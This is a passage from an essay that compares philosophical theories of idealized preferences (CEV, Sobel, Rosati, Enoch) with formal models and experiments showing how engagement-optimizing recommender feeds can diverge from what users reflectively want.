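Yudkowsky would also require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In his example, our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. This would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today. If people's wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, he would have the system shut down safely or call a programmer instead of guessing.

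He meant all this only as a starting procedure. It would first work out what procedure humanity would prefer, and that procedure might not involve extrapolating anyone's wishes.

Yudkowsky declared the essay obsolete before he had finished it. Two days after setting out his plan, he decided that he had confused a starting procedure with a description of a pleasant world to live in, and that his rules about agreement belonged in the description. He added that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he judged CEV unworkable for a first attempt at highly advanced AI, because human values are too complex for developers to get such a target right without earlier tries. This engineering objection leaves open whether CEV would be the right target for developers who could hit it.

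### Comparing lives

An adviser can't say which life would be best for someone without understanding what each would be like. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this makes the full-information approach unworkable.

The adviser could live through all the person's possible lives in turn, remembering each one, but the earlier lives would change how the later ones felt. In Sobel's example, an adviser who remembered many lives could no longer experience a first kiss as someone who had never kissed anybody. The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. Each first kiss would then feel like a first kiss, but the adviser would be left with many verdicts, each made by someone with different tastes, and no obvious standpoint for weighing them.

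Connie Rosati raised a similar problem in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995), reviewing the paper, explains that choosing peach ice cream over licorice doesn't change what kind of person you are, but choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness does, because it takes a different sort of person to appreciate each. Someone who could fully appreciate both would have to be so changeable that they would have no stable personality from which to prefer one.

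The forum post *Against utilitarianism* collects several replies. Anton Tupa argues that an adviser can judge a life from facts about it, without taking up the point of view of the person living it. Stephen Campbell would compare lives two at a time and accept a rough ranking. The post argues that Sobel must assume the adviser never makes mistakes, and that this is too much to ask of any moral system. One reader suggests that if well-informed versions of a person would disagree about which of two lives to recommend, the lives may be incomparable.

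Norlin points out that Rosati's arguments only work against theories that give the adviser all information. A theory could instead give the adviser only what the person is capable of knowing. This seems the best reply for most practical purposes. To decide what to show the reader tonight, a system has to predict whether he would still want the posts after learning a few things about them, which doesn't require comparing his life with a monk's. Rosati's arguments are a bigger problem for any plan to rank whole lives or whole futures, which CEV might require.

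Sobel has become more sympathetic to informed-desire accounts of well-being since 1994. In his 2009 paper he calls them the most plausible accounts available, though he doesn't claim to have answered every objection.

### How the facts arrive

In a 1988 article on Brandt, David Velleman objected that the same facts can be presented in many forms, which affect people's desires differently. A reader might feel nothing on learning that a thread attracted 40,000 comments mocking someone, but feel sick after reading 50 of them aloud. Brandt asked for an "ideally vivid" presentation, but didn't specify whether that means using the number, the comments or a photograph of the victim. Using all three doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to decide how long the reader spends on each.

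One could exclude from ideal reflection any technique that would persuade people regardless of its message, such as hypnosis or stirring music. This would rule out a lot of manipulation, but it wouldn't help in choosing between an honest statistic and an honest photograph.

The order in which someone learns the facts can also affect what they want. Suppose the reader is deciding whether his feed should show him posts that ridicule wrongdoers by name, and two true stories are relevant. In one, a landlord refused to rent to families the town's norm discriminated against, until a mocking thread shamed him into stopping. In the other, a shop manager screamed at a trainee, and after a similar thread about her, the manager lost her job and was afraid to leave home for a year.

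The reader draws a principle from the first story and uses it to judge the second. If his feeling about the second story conflicts with the principle, he tries to explain that feeling. This is a fairly sensible way to reflect, since someone who reopened every settled question would never finish.

| | Landlord's story first | Manager's story first |
|---|---|---|
| Principle he draws | People who abuse their power deserve public ridicule | Nobody deserves public ridicule, whatever they have done |
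| Reaction to the other story | He pities the manager, but puts this down to squeamishness | He is glad about the landlord, but puts this down to a taste for revenge |
| Verdict on the posts | Keep them | Remove them |

A person could reach different views depending on the order in which he considers the same facts, even if his views are consistent in each case. Asking him whether he reflected well wouldn't settle which result is better, because in each case he would approve of the order that led to what he now believes.

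He could do better by considering both stories together before drawing any principle. But he would still have to weigh the injustice the thread stopped against the manager's terrible year, and more facts about the landlord and the manager would not necessarily settle that.

Perhaps the two versions of the reader would agree again after further reflection. Even ten stories can be read in 3,628,800 different orders (10 × 9 × 8 and so on), but a system that could predict his reactions might simulate a sample of them. If he ended up removing the posts in 95% of the orders, the order would hardly matter. If he removed them in only half, he would have no idealized preference about the posts for the system to find.

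An even split is an example of what Yudkowsky calls "spread", and he advises leaving options open until people have decided for themselves. But a feed has to show the reader something tonight. The designer could ask the reader what he wants in the meantime, but this would mean going back to what he actually endorses.

Such splits may be common. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, rather than having them already formed. If so, people who consider the same reasons in a different order would plausibly sometimes construct different preferences.

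### Advice from a stranger

Even if reflection led to one answer, the actual person might not care about it. Rosati argues that what is good for people has to connect with what they care about, and that a person's fully informed self may care about very different things. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely points out her friends' faults. Her fully informed self would need empathy to understand how this makes them feel, but if the woman has none, she may not be moved by what that self wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate doesn't have to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary self who loves chocolate would want her to.

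According to Robert Noggle's *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, people are attracted to desire-based theories because they think the standards for judging a person's life should not be completely alien to that person's own goals. An adviser whose goals were unfamiliar to the person would bring back the problem these theories were meant to avoid.

One reply is to reject Rosati's requirement. Sarch (2010) examines five arguments for the idea that something can be good for a person only if they can care about it, and finds that none succeeds. If Sarch is right, considerate friendships could be good for the woman even if she can't care about them. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, instead counts people's ideals among their motives. If the woman would like to be kinder than she is, she has more in common with the empathetic adviser.

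Sobel thinks the problem is easy to exaggerate. Travellers ask local people where to eat, and don't feel threatened by the possibility that they will end up wanting a dish they have never heard of. Parents say "try it, you might like it", and this is a good reason to try it.

Sobel's examples are convincing partly because people can check the advice by eating the food. Advice that depends on years of education or on a different personality is much harder to check. Yudkowsky accepts a similar limit on advice between friends. He thinks that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should drop it, because people are bad at extrapolating what someone else would want and too fond of running each other's lives. But he doesn't extend the rule to very powerful machines. He thinks a genie that warned Fred about a dangerous wish, and then granted it because he insisted, wouldn't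 be helping him.

Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that people can't spend their lives trying to approximate the selves they would become under ideal conditions. They have to create themselves, often here and now. The reader might decide tonight to be someone who doesn't laugh at strangers, without first finding out what a perfectly informed version of him would think. If Carlsmith is right, a system that overrode this decision because it predicted he would ideally prefer something else would take away a choice that was his to make.

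### Why idealize at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch objects that many of these theories give no good reason for improving people's desires in the first place. In his example, as Sobel summarises it, checking a watch's batteries makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be correct, and nobody would have a reason to check.

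The philosophers Enoch criticises hold that people's desires make things good for them, just as, in his example, the time would be whatever the watch showed. If the woman's desire to marry her sweetheart makes the marriage good for her, it is unclear why anyone should correct that desire. If correcting it helps her find out what is good for her regardless of what she desires, her desires are only evidence, and something else makes the marriage good or bad.

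Idealizers could say that their theories give better answers. Enoch replies that many possible theories could give the same answers, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Idealizers could also point out that people already trust their desires more after learning about their options. Enoch thinks this is because people believe, rightly or wrongly, that they are discovering values that exist independently of their desires. He concedes that the objection doesn't work against philosophers who openly propose to revise our ordinary ideas about value, and Sobel notes that many idealizers do this.

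Sobel thinks Enoch has missed the most obvious reason to idealize, which is to give people an accurate idea of what they are choosing. The woman wants a marriage that exists only in her imagination, so in a sense she doesn't want the real one. Sobel compares idealizing to a careful test of somebody's favourite ice cream. The testers might cleanse the person's palate between flavours and vary the order so that the person tastes each flavour as it really is, and they don't need to know which one ought to win. Enoch answered Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

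Sobel's reason is a good one for a system to consider what the reader would want if he knew what the threads do to people, but it doesn't justify also imagining him kinder, calmer or more consistent, or leaving out his malice as Harsanyi would. A designer would need another reason for each of these changes, such as the reader's own wish to be kinder, or an open moral judgement that malice shouldn't count.

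Designers can also avoid Enoch's objection by dropping the claim that idealized preferences make things good. They could say instead that the system serves people's interests, and that what people would want with better information is evidence of what those interests are. The comparison with a watch would then be fair. But designers would need an independent account of people's interests, which many idealizers hoped to avoid needing.

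### Looking for a proxy

Nobody has observed a fully informed preference. Gabriel points out that a system that aims at informed preferences has to correct the preferences it observes, so the method is no longer strictly empirical. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about behaviour also applies, because the system can't correct people's mistakes without assuming which of their choices are mistakes.

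A learner therefore needs an observable proxy that comes reasonably close to the idealized preference. The best proxy depends on what people are likely to get wrong.

| Proxy | Likely to be close when | Likely to be far off when |
|---|---|---|
| Private behaviour | People have tried the options and soon feel the effects | Harms are slow or hidden, the choice comes once in a lifetime, or habit takes over |
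| Public endorsement | The question is how to treat others, and critics can reply safely | People face penalties for disagreeing, or the people affected are absent |
| Considered judgement after deliberation | The question is unfamiliar and the answer depends on facts that people can learn | People have to imagine an experience they have never had, or the order of the material decides the result |

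Private behaviour is good evidence of what people would want after ideal reflection in matters of mere taste, such as ice cream. Sobel notes that people have unusually good access to the relevant information in these cases, since they have often tried the options. Experience can also correct desires without much reflection. Railton thinks that people tend to learn to want what is good for them when they can feel the results. If Lonnie drinks milk on one trip and water on the next, he may come to want water when he feels ill abroad, even if he never learns about dehydration. The drinks that many experienced travellers choose would then be good evidence of what Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, would recommend. The woman with the sweetheart, however, has no such experience and may not get a second chance to learn.

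The reader has opened hundreds of threads that humiliate people, so in one sense he is choosing from experience. But the people in the threads suffer most of the harm, and he doesn't feel it. Even his own loss of sleep comes hours after he clicks. His hundreds of clicks may therefore be weaker evidence of his informed preferences than choosing a dozen ice creams would be.

Public endorsement can help him because other people can tell him about harms he hasn't noticed. Yudkowsky wanted CEV to account for how people would influence one another, rather than model what each would become by making decisions in isolation. An open argument in which the manager and the landlord's tenants could all speak would be a small, real-life version of this.

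Considered judgement after deliberation looks most like idealization, because people get information and time before they answer. It is probably the best proxy for a new public question, such as whether the town should let landlords use AI to screen tenants. Most residents would have no experience of this, and they could learn a lot in a weekend. But they would still not have full information, and the choice and order of speakers may affect the result. Deliberation is also less useful for questions like Sobel's pineapple, where people would learn more from tasting the fruit than from discussing it for a weekend.

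Some of these proxies can be tested on small changes in what a person knows. A researcher could make one prediction from the reader's clicks, one from his public statements and one from his considered judgements about what he will do after learning that the person in a thread has begged people to take it down. The researcher could then tell him and see which prediction was right, just as anyone could check a guess about what Fred wants by opening the boxes. The result would be good evidence about the effect of that one fact, though what the reader does next might be another lapse. No such experiment could show what he would want after learning everything, and the longer he reflected, the more the order in which he learned things would affect the result.

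### What idealization leaves open

Either private behaviour or public endorsement can be the better guide to what someone would want after ideal reflection. Huck Finn's private conduct is probably the better guide to what he would want with a fuller understanding of Jim and of slavery. For the reader of humiliating posts, it is probably the norm he affirms. To make these guesses, a designer needs a view of which mistakes each of them is making.

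Choosing a theory of ideal reflection already means taking a side on whether behaviour or endorsement should count for more, because the theories differ in what reflection starts from and what it can change. Brandt starts from people's desires and tests them against facts, so a desire that no fact can change survives. Yudkowsky asks what people would want if they were more like the people they wish to be, which lets their aspirations override their desires. Frankfurt gives similar weight to second-order desires, which are desires about what to desire. Suppose a reader wants to see humiliating posts and wishes he didn't, but no fact would change his desire. Brandt's method would keep the desire, and Yudkowsky's would probably remove it.

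It is also an open question whether a system should serve a person's idealized preferences. The town official knows that the discriminatory norm is unfair and that he would lose his job by criticising it. An adviser concerned only with the official's good might want him to keep defending the norm in public. A system that served the official could help him write a speech defending it, but one that served the town would also have to consider the families the norm excludes and what they would want after the same reflection.

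## Formal models of a person with conflicting preferences

A designer who has decided to serve people's reflective preferences will usually still have to infer them from records of what people did. Economists and computer scientists have modelled people whose impulses conflict with their reflective preferences, and the models show when behaviour is a misleading guide to those preferences. But the modeller has to decide which side of the conflict counts as the person's benefit, because the mathematics doesn't determine this.

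### The smart pantry

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, imagine a smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and orders more of it. Its maker only wants owners to be happy with it in the long run. The pantry reliably restocks milk and finds new foods that the owner likes. But she can't stop eating Doritos when they are in front of her, so she used to keep only a few small bags in the house. The pantry gradually replaces these with large bags, then orders more of them, and she ends up eating far more than she wants to.

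The pantry accurately predicts what she will eat, but its maker promised that it would learn her preferences. Kleinberg and colleagues call this an inversion problem, because the builder has to work backwards from behaviour to a mental state that the data don't measure. By "preferences" they mean what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously, and they accept that nobody can hope to measure true preferences.

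Ten more years of records might let the pantry predict exactly how much she will eat on a wet Thursday, but they wouldn't show whether she was glad to have the bag there. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this with sonar. A submarine's instruments record how long a sound takes to return, and the crew can convert this into a distance only because physicists know how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound in water. Without that physics, recording more echoes wouldn't help the crew work out the distance. Inferring mental states from behaviour similarly requires a psychological model of how those states lead to actions.

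The same problem arises without temptation. Developers usually train X-ray-reading systems on radiologists' diagnoses, and radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. The system therefore learns the errors caused by tiredness along with the radiologists' expertise. A robot umpire trained on the calls of baseball umpires would likewise learn an irregular oval strike zone instead of the rectangle in the rulebook. Anyone can find the umpires' errors by checking the rulebook, but there is no comparable standard for how many Doritos somebody wants.

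Developers can make progress without a complete theory of the mind. For example, people click on the top search results partly because they are at the top. Once researchers had measured this effect with eye-tracking, engineers could correct for it and produce better rankings.

### A user with two systems

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person scrolling through a feed. They assume that the company running the feed wants only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Any harm in the model therefore comes from misunderstanding users, not from greed.

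The user has an impulsive side, "system 1", which reacts to the current item, and a reflective side, "system 2", which plans ahead. Four numbers describe what happens:

- **v** is the average value of an item to the reflective self, as long as it still wants more.
- **W** is the value of spending the same time elsewhere, such as in bed.
- **q** is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
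- **p** is the chance that an item makes the user go on to the next one on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

Each session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self still wants more. After each item, it has a 1 − q chance of having had enough, so this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each of these items is worth v − W more than the alternative.

In the second phase, the reflective self is done and gets nothing from further items, but the user can't leave until an item fails to trigger the impulse. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, and each costs the user W, the value of the time. Adding the two phases gives the expected session length T and the expected benefit S:

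T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the site, and it foresees the impulsive phase. If S would be negative, the user stays away.

If v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, the first phase lasts five items on average and gives a benefit of 5.

| Moreishness (p) | Expected session length (T) | Expected benefit (S) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
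| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 | 0, because the user stays away |

A company that measures only session length would see steady improvement over the first four rows. But the user didn't want any of the added items, and each one reduces the user's benefit by 1 unit, so the benefit falls as fast as the sessions lengthen.

As long as the user still gets some benefit from the feed, the company can lengthen sessions by making it slightly more moreish, without losing the user. Session length therefore peaks at the point where the benefit reaches zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this for any feed where only moreishness changes and the items start out worth more than the alternative. If the company makes the feed any more moreish, the user quits "cold turkey". Someone who took the longer sessions as a sign of happiness would not expect this.

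### When longer sessions are better

In a contrasting example, Kleinberg and colleagues keep moreishness at zero while the company improves quality, which raises both v and q. If v rises from 2 to 2.1 and q from 0.8 to 0.9, the average session lengthens from 5 items to 10 and the benefit rises from 5 to 11. The most moreish feed in the table also averaged 10 items but produced no benefit.

Looking at the full distribution of session lengths wouldn't always help, because p and q affect it in the same way. A feed with q at 0.8 and p at 0.5 has the same distribution as one with q at 0.5 and p at 0.8, and sessions average six items with both. If v is 4 and W is 1, the first feed gives a benefit of 14 and the second a benefit of 2.

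Often the same change makes content both better and harder to put down. Suppose v rises with p, from 2 when p is 0 towards 3 as p approaches 1, with W and q at 1 and 0.8 as before. The benefit is then highest when p is about 0.55 and sessions average about six items. A company maximizing session length would keep raising p to about 0.90, where sessions average more than 14 items and the benefit is again zero. Here a feed with no moreishness would also be worse for the user than a moderately moreish one.

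Session length can be a misleading measure of benefit even when impulse plays no part. A short video on fixing a tap might have v at 3 and q at 0.5, which gives two items and a benefit of 4. A padded series that takes longer to explain the same repair might have v at 1.5 and q at 0.8, which gives five items and a benefit of 2.5.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that the content producing the longest sessions can benefit users less than other content would for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the reflective self's interest for longer but have less value per item. If nothing on a site is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximizing session length is nearly the best thing a company can do for its users.

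A company could look for clues about which kind of feed it has. If many users leave as soon as a reminder to take a break appears, impulse was probably keeping them there. If the benefit that users report in surveys rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too hard to stop consuming. The number of people who visit is also a clue, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. This is a reason to train recommenders on return visits. But Kleinberg and colleagues point out that the lessons from design changes depend on the designer's assumptions about how those changes affect users, which data alone can't supply.

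The clue from visits also depends on users correctly predicting how a session will go. With the numbers in the table, a user who believed p was 0.8 would expect a benefit of 1 and open the site. If p were actually 0.9, the session would average 14 items and leave the user 4 units worse off. Someone who kept making this mistake would keep coming back, so real feeds could do more harm than the model allows.

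### Whose benefit the model counts

S measures only the reflective self's benefit. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could say the user simply has two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they choose to treat the reflective ones as the "actual" preferences and the impulsive ones as an obstacle.

The result depends on the model's choice to leave an item's appeal to the impulsive self out of S. If each item in the second phase also gave the user 1 unit of pleasure, and that pleasure counted towards S, it would cancel the value of the lost time, and the benefit would stay at 5 however moreish the feed became. If the pleasure were worth more than 1 unit, longer sessions would make the user better off. The company's data would be the same in each case.

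The assumption is reasonable for someone who scrolls past midnight without enjoying it, but less convincing as a general rule. Huck Finn's considered judgement, for example, was worse than what he did. Kleinberg and colleagues themselves note that automatic responses can be better than deliberate ones, sometimes substantially, when people are well practised in a predictable environment.

Their pantry owner doesn't side entirely with her reflective self either. She thinks a life without Doritos would be no life at all, and the small bags are a "peace treaty" that partly satisfies her appetite. A pantry that respected the treaty would have to give her appetite some weight. One could reply that her reflective self has already weighed the pleasure of Doritos and settled on small bags. But then the pantry would have to learn what she settled on, which it couldn't infer from her appetite or from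 a general policy of restraint.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a similar distinction in work by Anwar and Hardt, where a recommender exploits the gap between what tempts users and what serves their long-term interests.

### Respecting choices that conflict

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) try to measure welfare without deciding which self is real. They treat a person's choices as a guide to welfare simply because the person made them, whether or not they reflect a consistent preference. Under their main rule, one option is better for a person than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available.

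Bernheim and Rangel separate the options from "ancillary conditions", which may affect a choice but don't bear on how good the options are. Examples include when the person chooses, how the options are presented and which one is the default. If a person's choice between two options changes with these conditions, Bernheim and Rangel's rule doesn't rank them.

Suppose that on Sunday the pantry's owner orders a small bag of Doritos for Tuesday, but on Tuesday evening she would choose a large one. The rule doesn't determine which size is better for her, so the pantry can't tell which to buy. But if she never chooses to go without on either day when she could have a small bag, then by this rule a small bag is better for her than nothing, and the pantry shouldn't ban Doritos.

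Her pattern of choices can't show whether to trust Sunday's choice or Tuesday's. This may seem too cautious, since many people would trust the one she made on Sunday, away from temptation. Bernheim and Rangel reply that others would trust Tuesday's, because people may appreciate a reward properly only in the moment and over-intellectualize it from a distance.

Asking her which of the two choices to follow wouldn't help either. She would have to answer before Tuesday evening, so her answer would be another choice made in advance. This is a problem for Brown's suggestion that recommenders ask people what they want to be shown, if the answers are meant to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences to follow. The answers could still be useful evidence of what the person thinks when calm.

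Counting how often the owner holds each preference doesn't work either, because the result depends on which occasions are counted. She may prefer the small bag at almost every moment of the week except Tuesday evening, so counting moments seems to favour that one. But if she mostly faces the choice when she is already hungry, counting only the times she chooses would favour the large bag.

Bernheim and Rangel do allow some choices to be set aside as "suspect", mainly when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose somebody chooses one thing after hearing the options described, and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, it makes sense to go by the first choice. American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. A planner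 can disregard this choice and go by what the visitors do when they are paying attention. On this account, a mistake is a suspect choice that the person's non-suspect choices contradict.

They also apply this to addiction. Citing evidence from neuroscience, they argue that repeated drug use makes the brain's system for forecasting rewards malfunction when the user encounters drug-related cues. Choices made in other conditions, such as a commitment made in advance, are then a better guide to the user's welfare.

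The reader of humiliating posts is a harder case. If he opens a thread because he mistakes it for a news story, the click is suspect. If he knows what is in it and opens it even though he thinks he shouldn't, he is akratic, but he hasn't misunderstood anything. Bernheim and Rangel mention in a footnote that impairments which stop people from doing what they want might matter too. To exclude all his late-night clicks on that basis, a designer would need evidence of an impairment, because the reader's regret in the morning only shows that his choices conflict.

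Their theory therefore gives little guidance in many of the cases where people most want it. That seems better than settling the conflict with a formula and not saying so. Anyone who wants a more definite answer has to say which choices they are leaving out and why, and others can then dispute that decision.

### Is there a rational agent inside?

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt that people always have consistent preferences to recover. They use "preference purification" for attempts to reconstruct what someone would have chosen without reasoning errors and use the result to measure welfare. They argue that this pictures a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped in a psychological shell, which gives the agent bad information and carries out its decisions badly. They consider Bernheim and Rangel's approach similar,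 because it excludes choices made while a person's reasoning was impaired.

In one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who already had the mug and were deciding whether to sell it valued it at $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is hardly a good reason to value it more than twice as much, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

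Choosing a week in advance doesn't remove the problem. In another experiment, workers chose a free snack for the following week from options that included apples and Mars bars. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch, regardless of what time the snack would arrive. A designer who trusted people's plans over their impulses would therefore still have to decide which plans to trust.

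Infante and colleagues' main argument concerns Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is more prominent. They imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but unlimited information, attention, intelligence and self-control. He knows everything about how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he might still find that neither is better overall, because principles of reasoning need not produce a single ranking from such different considerations. If so, he makes no mistake by following his inclination and taking whichever is more prominent. In that case, Joe has no hidden preference that the cafeteria could satisfy by rearranging the counter.

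Infante and colleagues argue against treating system 2 as the inner agent. The fast, automatic processes evolved first, they point out, and the reflective processes of system 2 may mainly help when the automatic ones run into difficulty. There is no obvious reason to expect processes that evolved later, in that role, to have complete and consistent preferences of their own.

They accept that some mistakes are clear. A household that pays more for exactly the same electricity has presumably made one, since people would rather pay less. They also think a two-system model may be a reasonable way to represent drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit.

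*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends preference purification by distinguishing procedural from structural rationality. Structural rationality usually means that a person's attitudes fit together, whatever process produced them. Purifying preferences could then mean making them coherent, without the implausible assumption that people have a perfect reasoner hidden inside them. But Joe would be coherent whether he always chose cake or always chose fruit, so coherence alone can't determine which he should get.

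The objection is serious for designers who hope to find a precise ideal feed for each user. In the two-system model, the reflective self is always either done or not done, but a real person at eleven at night may have no settled view about whether to read another item. Rougher judgements can still be correct. In the most moreish feed that the user would still open, half of the items come after the reflective self is done. The user could be unsure about several of these and still be right that the sessions are much too long. Similarly, the pantry's owner may have no view about whether four small bags are better than five, but she knows she didn't want the house full of large ones.

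### What it costs users to steer an algorithm

Users could try to correct the algorithm themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models how far ahead they would have to look for this to be worthwhile. In the model, a user's reflective system 2 decides whether to accept a recommendation, and their impulsive system 1 determines how long they stay with it. The algorithm learns from whether users accept its recommendations and aims to maximize engagement.

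One of Shirali's examples is a listener who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of singer X, whose songs are absorbing and distracting. If an X recommendation keeps the listener playing songs for twice as long as a calm one, the algorithm will keep recommending X unless the listener refuses it more than half the time. By refusing, the listener shows the algorithm what kind of user they are, but gives up some music they would have enjoyed.

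Suppose that accepting calm music is worth 10 units to the listener and accepting X is worth 8. If most other users want X, the algorithm will recommend X by default. In the simplest case, one refusal changes its mind. That costs the listener 8 units now and gains 2 at each later step, so it is worthwhile only for someone who looks more than five steps ahead. In general, the listener's horizon has to be longer than:

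r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

Here r(b) is the reward from the better option and r(a) the reward from the tempting one. If X were worth 9 units, the critical horizon would double to 10 steps. When the two options are close in value, the listener needs more foresight to steer, but also loses less at each step by not steering. Listeners with shorter horizons accept X every time, so the algorithm in effect aligns them to its objective.

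Shirali finds that a small button for showing disinterest makes steering easier, even if clicking it is a slight nuisance. Suppose a click reduces the listener's utility by 1 unit. The listener can click to show what they want and still accept X almost half the time, which leaves them with about 3 units at that step instead of none. The critical horizon falls from 5 steps to 3.5. The model requires clicking to involve some loss of utility, but this loss can be much smaller than the loss from refusing the music.

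The model assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. Both assumptions may fail in practice, so steering is probably harder than it is in the model. Steering also changes what behaviour is evidence of. A listener who refuses a song they would have enjoyed is signalling to the algorithm, much like the person in Russell's assistance game who clears the table carefully to teach the robot. An algorithm that took the refusal as a sign of dislike would be wrong about that song, though it might still choose the right music afterwards.

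Shirali treats the same listener as a different type of user on another occasion, such as a free evening when they want to hear X for hours. The algorithm therefore has to learn what the listener wants in the current session. If it applied the listener's afternoon refusals to the evening, it would keep playing calm music to someone who wanted to hear X.

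## Experiments on feeds and recommendations

The models in the previous section assume that users can want something different from what holds their attention. Researchers have looked for this difference in real feeds and tested what happens when a recommender follows users' stated preferences instead of their clicks.

Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues write in *Human bias in algorithm design* that Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films but stream the lowbrow shows Netflix recommends. Social pressure probably doesn't explain this, because few people show anyone their watch list. Adding a film to the list is closer to private endorsement than to public endorsement, and it still conflicts with what the person watches.

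Most of the experiments compare engagement with survey answers. These answers are stated preferences, but people don't necessarily reflect before giving them, and answers given to an interviewer aren't private. A difference between clicks and answers also doesn't show which of the two a feed should be based on.

### Twitter's ranking and a chronological feed

Angry posts might get a lot of replies just because people choose to follow angry accounts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American users of Twitter, now X, to separate the algorithm's effect from the effect of such choices. The researchers collected the data in February 2023, and *PNAS Nexus* published the study in 2025.

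One feed held the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm had picked for the user. The algorithm ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. The other feed held the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. A browser extension collected the ranked tweets while an overlay hid them from participants. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and said what emotions the author expressed, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

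The researchers report differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much results vary. If results follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 SD means the average result in one feed is higher than about 68% of the results in the other, while a difference of 0.06 SD means it is higher than only 52%.

| Outcome | Ranked feed compared with the chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 SD |
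| Partisanship | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 SD |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness the reader felt | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Reader wanted more tweets like it (all tweets) | +0.06 SD |
| Reader wanted more tweets like it (political tweets) | −0.18 SD |

Twitter users slightly preferred the tweets that the algorithm picked to those in the chronological feed, but they preferred the chronological feed's political tweets. Milli and colleagues point out that, in Twitter's own experiments, people spent more time on the site when they had the algorithmic feed.

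This is good evidence that engagement can misrepresent what people say they want to read about politics, but weaker evidence about their considered views. Each participant answered several questions about each of roughly twenty tweets, and could answer only "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted to see more like each one, so they may have given many answers as quickly as they would click on a tweet. They did fill in the survey online, so they had no interviewer to impress.

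The participants were also younger than Twitter users in a national survey, and more of them were Democrats (56% compared with 43%). Algorithms partly shape even the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that an algorithm has shown them.

### A feed that follows stated preferences

Milli and colleagues used the same answers to simulate a different feed. A tweet scored 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if the user was indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more like it. The feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. For example, if a user said "yes" to six tweets, "indifferent" to eight and "no" to six, the feed would contain all six "yes" tweets and four randomly chosen "indifferent" ones.

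Tweets in the simulated feeds expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in Twitter's ranked feed. But hostility fell mainly because the simulated feeds left out posts from the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. The researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of feed in how the tweets affected readers' opinions of either side.

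The liberal may sincerely enjoy insults about conservatives, and might still want them after a week's thought. The survey would then have measured the preference correctly, but someone could still object to a feed that satisfies it. Harsanyi would have excluded such a preference from his utilitarianism if it came from malice.

The researchers also tried breaking ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility. This greatly reduced hostility and avoided showing readers more posts from their own side. In the example, the feed would still contain all six tweets the user asked for, but the other four places would go to the least hostile of the eight. The designers would be imposing their own standard only where the user had expressed no preference, which seems much easier to justify than leaving out a tweet the user asked for.

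Nobody used the simulated feeds, so the exercise can't show whether people would have valued them or kept coming back. The pool of tweets was also narrow, because engagement had already determined about half of the twenty. Readers might have welcomed polite tweets from their opponents if the pool had contained more of them.

### Friends from other groups

Following stated preferences seems to have the opposite effect when the groups are racial or religious. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) audited Facebook between March and October 2020. In the United States, 662 users shared their screens with an interviewer over Zoom. Of the first 60 posts in their feeds, they rated those from people on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). The interviewer noted each author's apparent race without telling the user.

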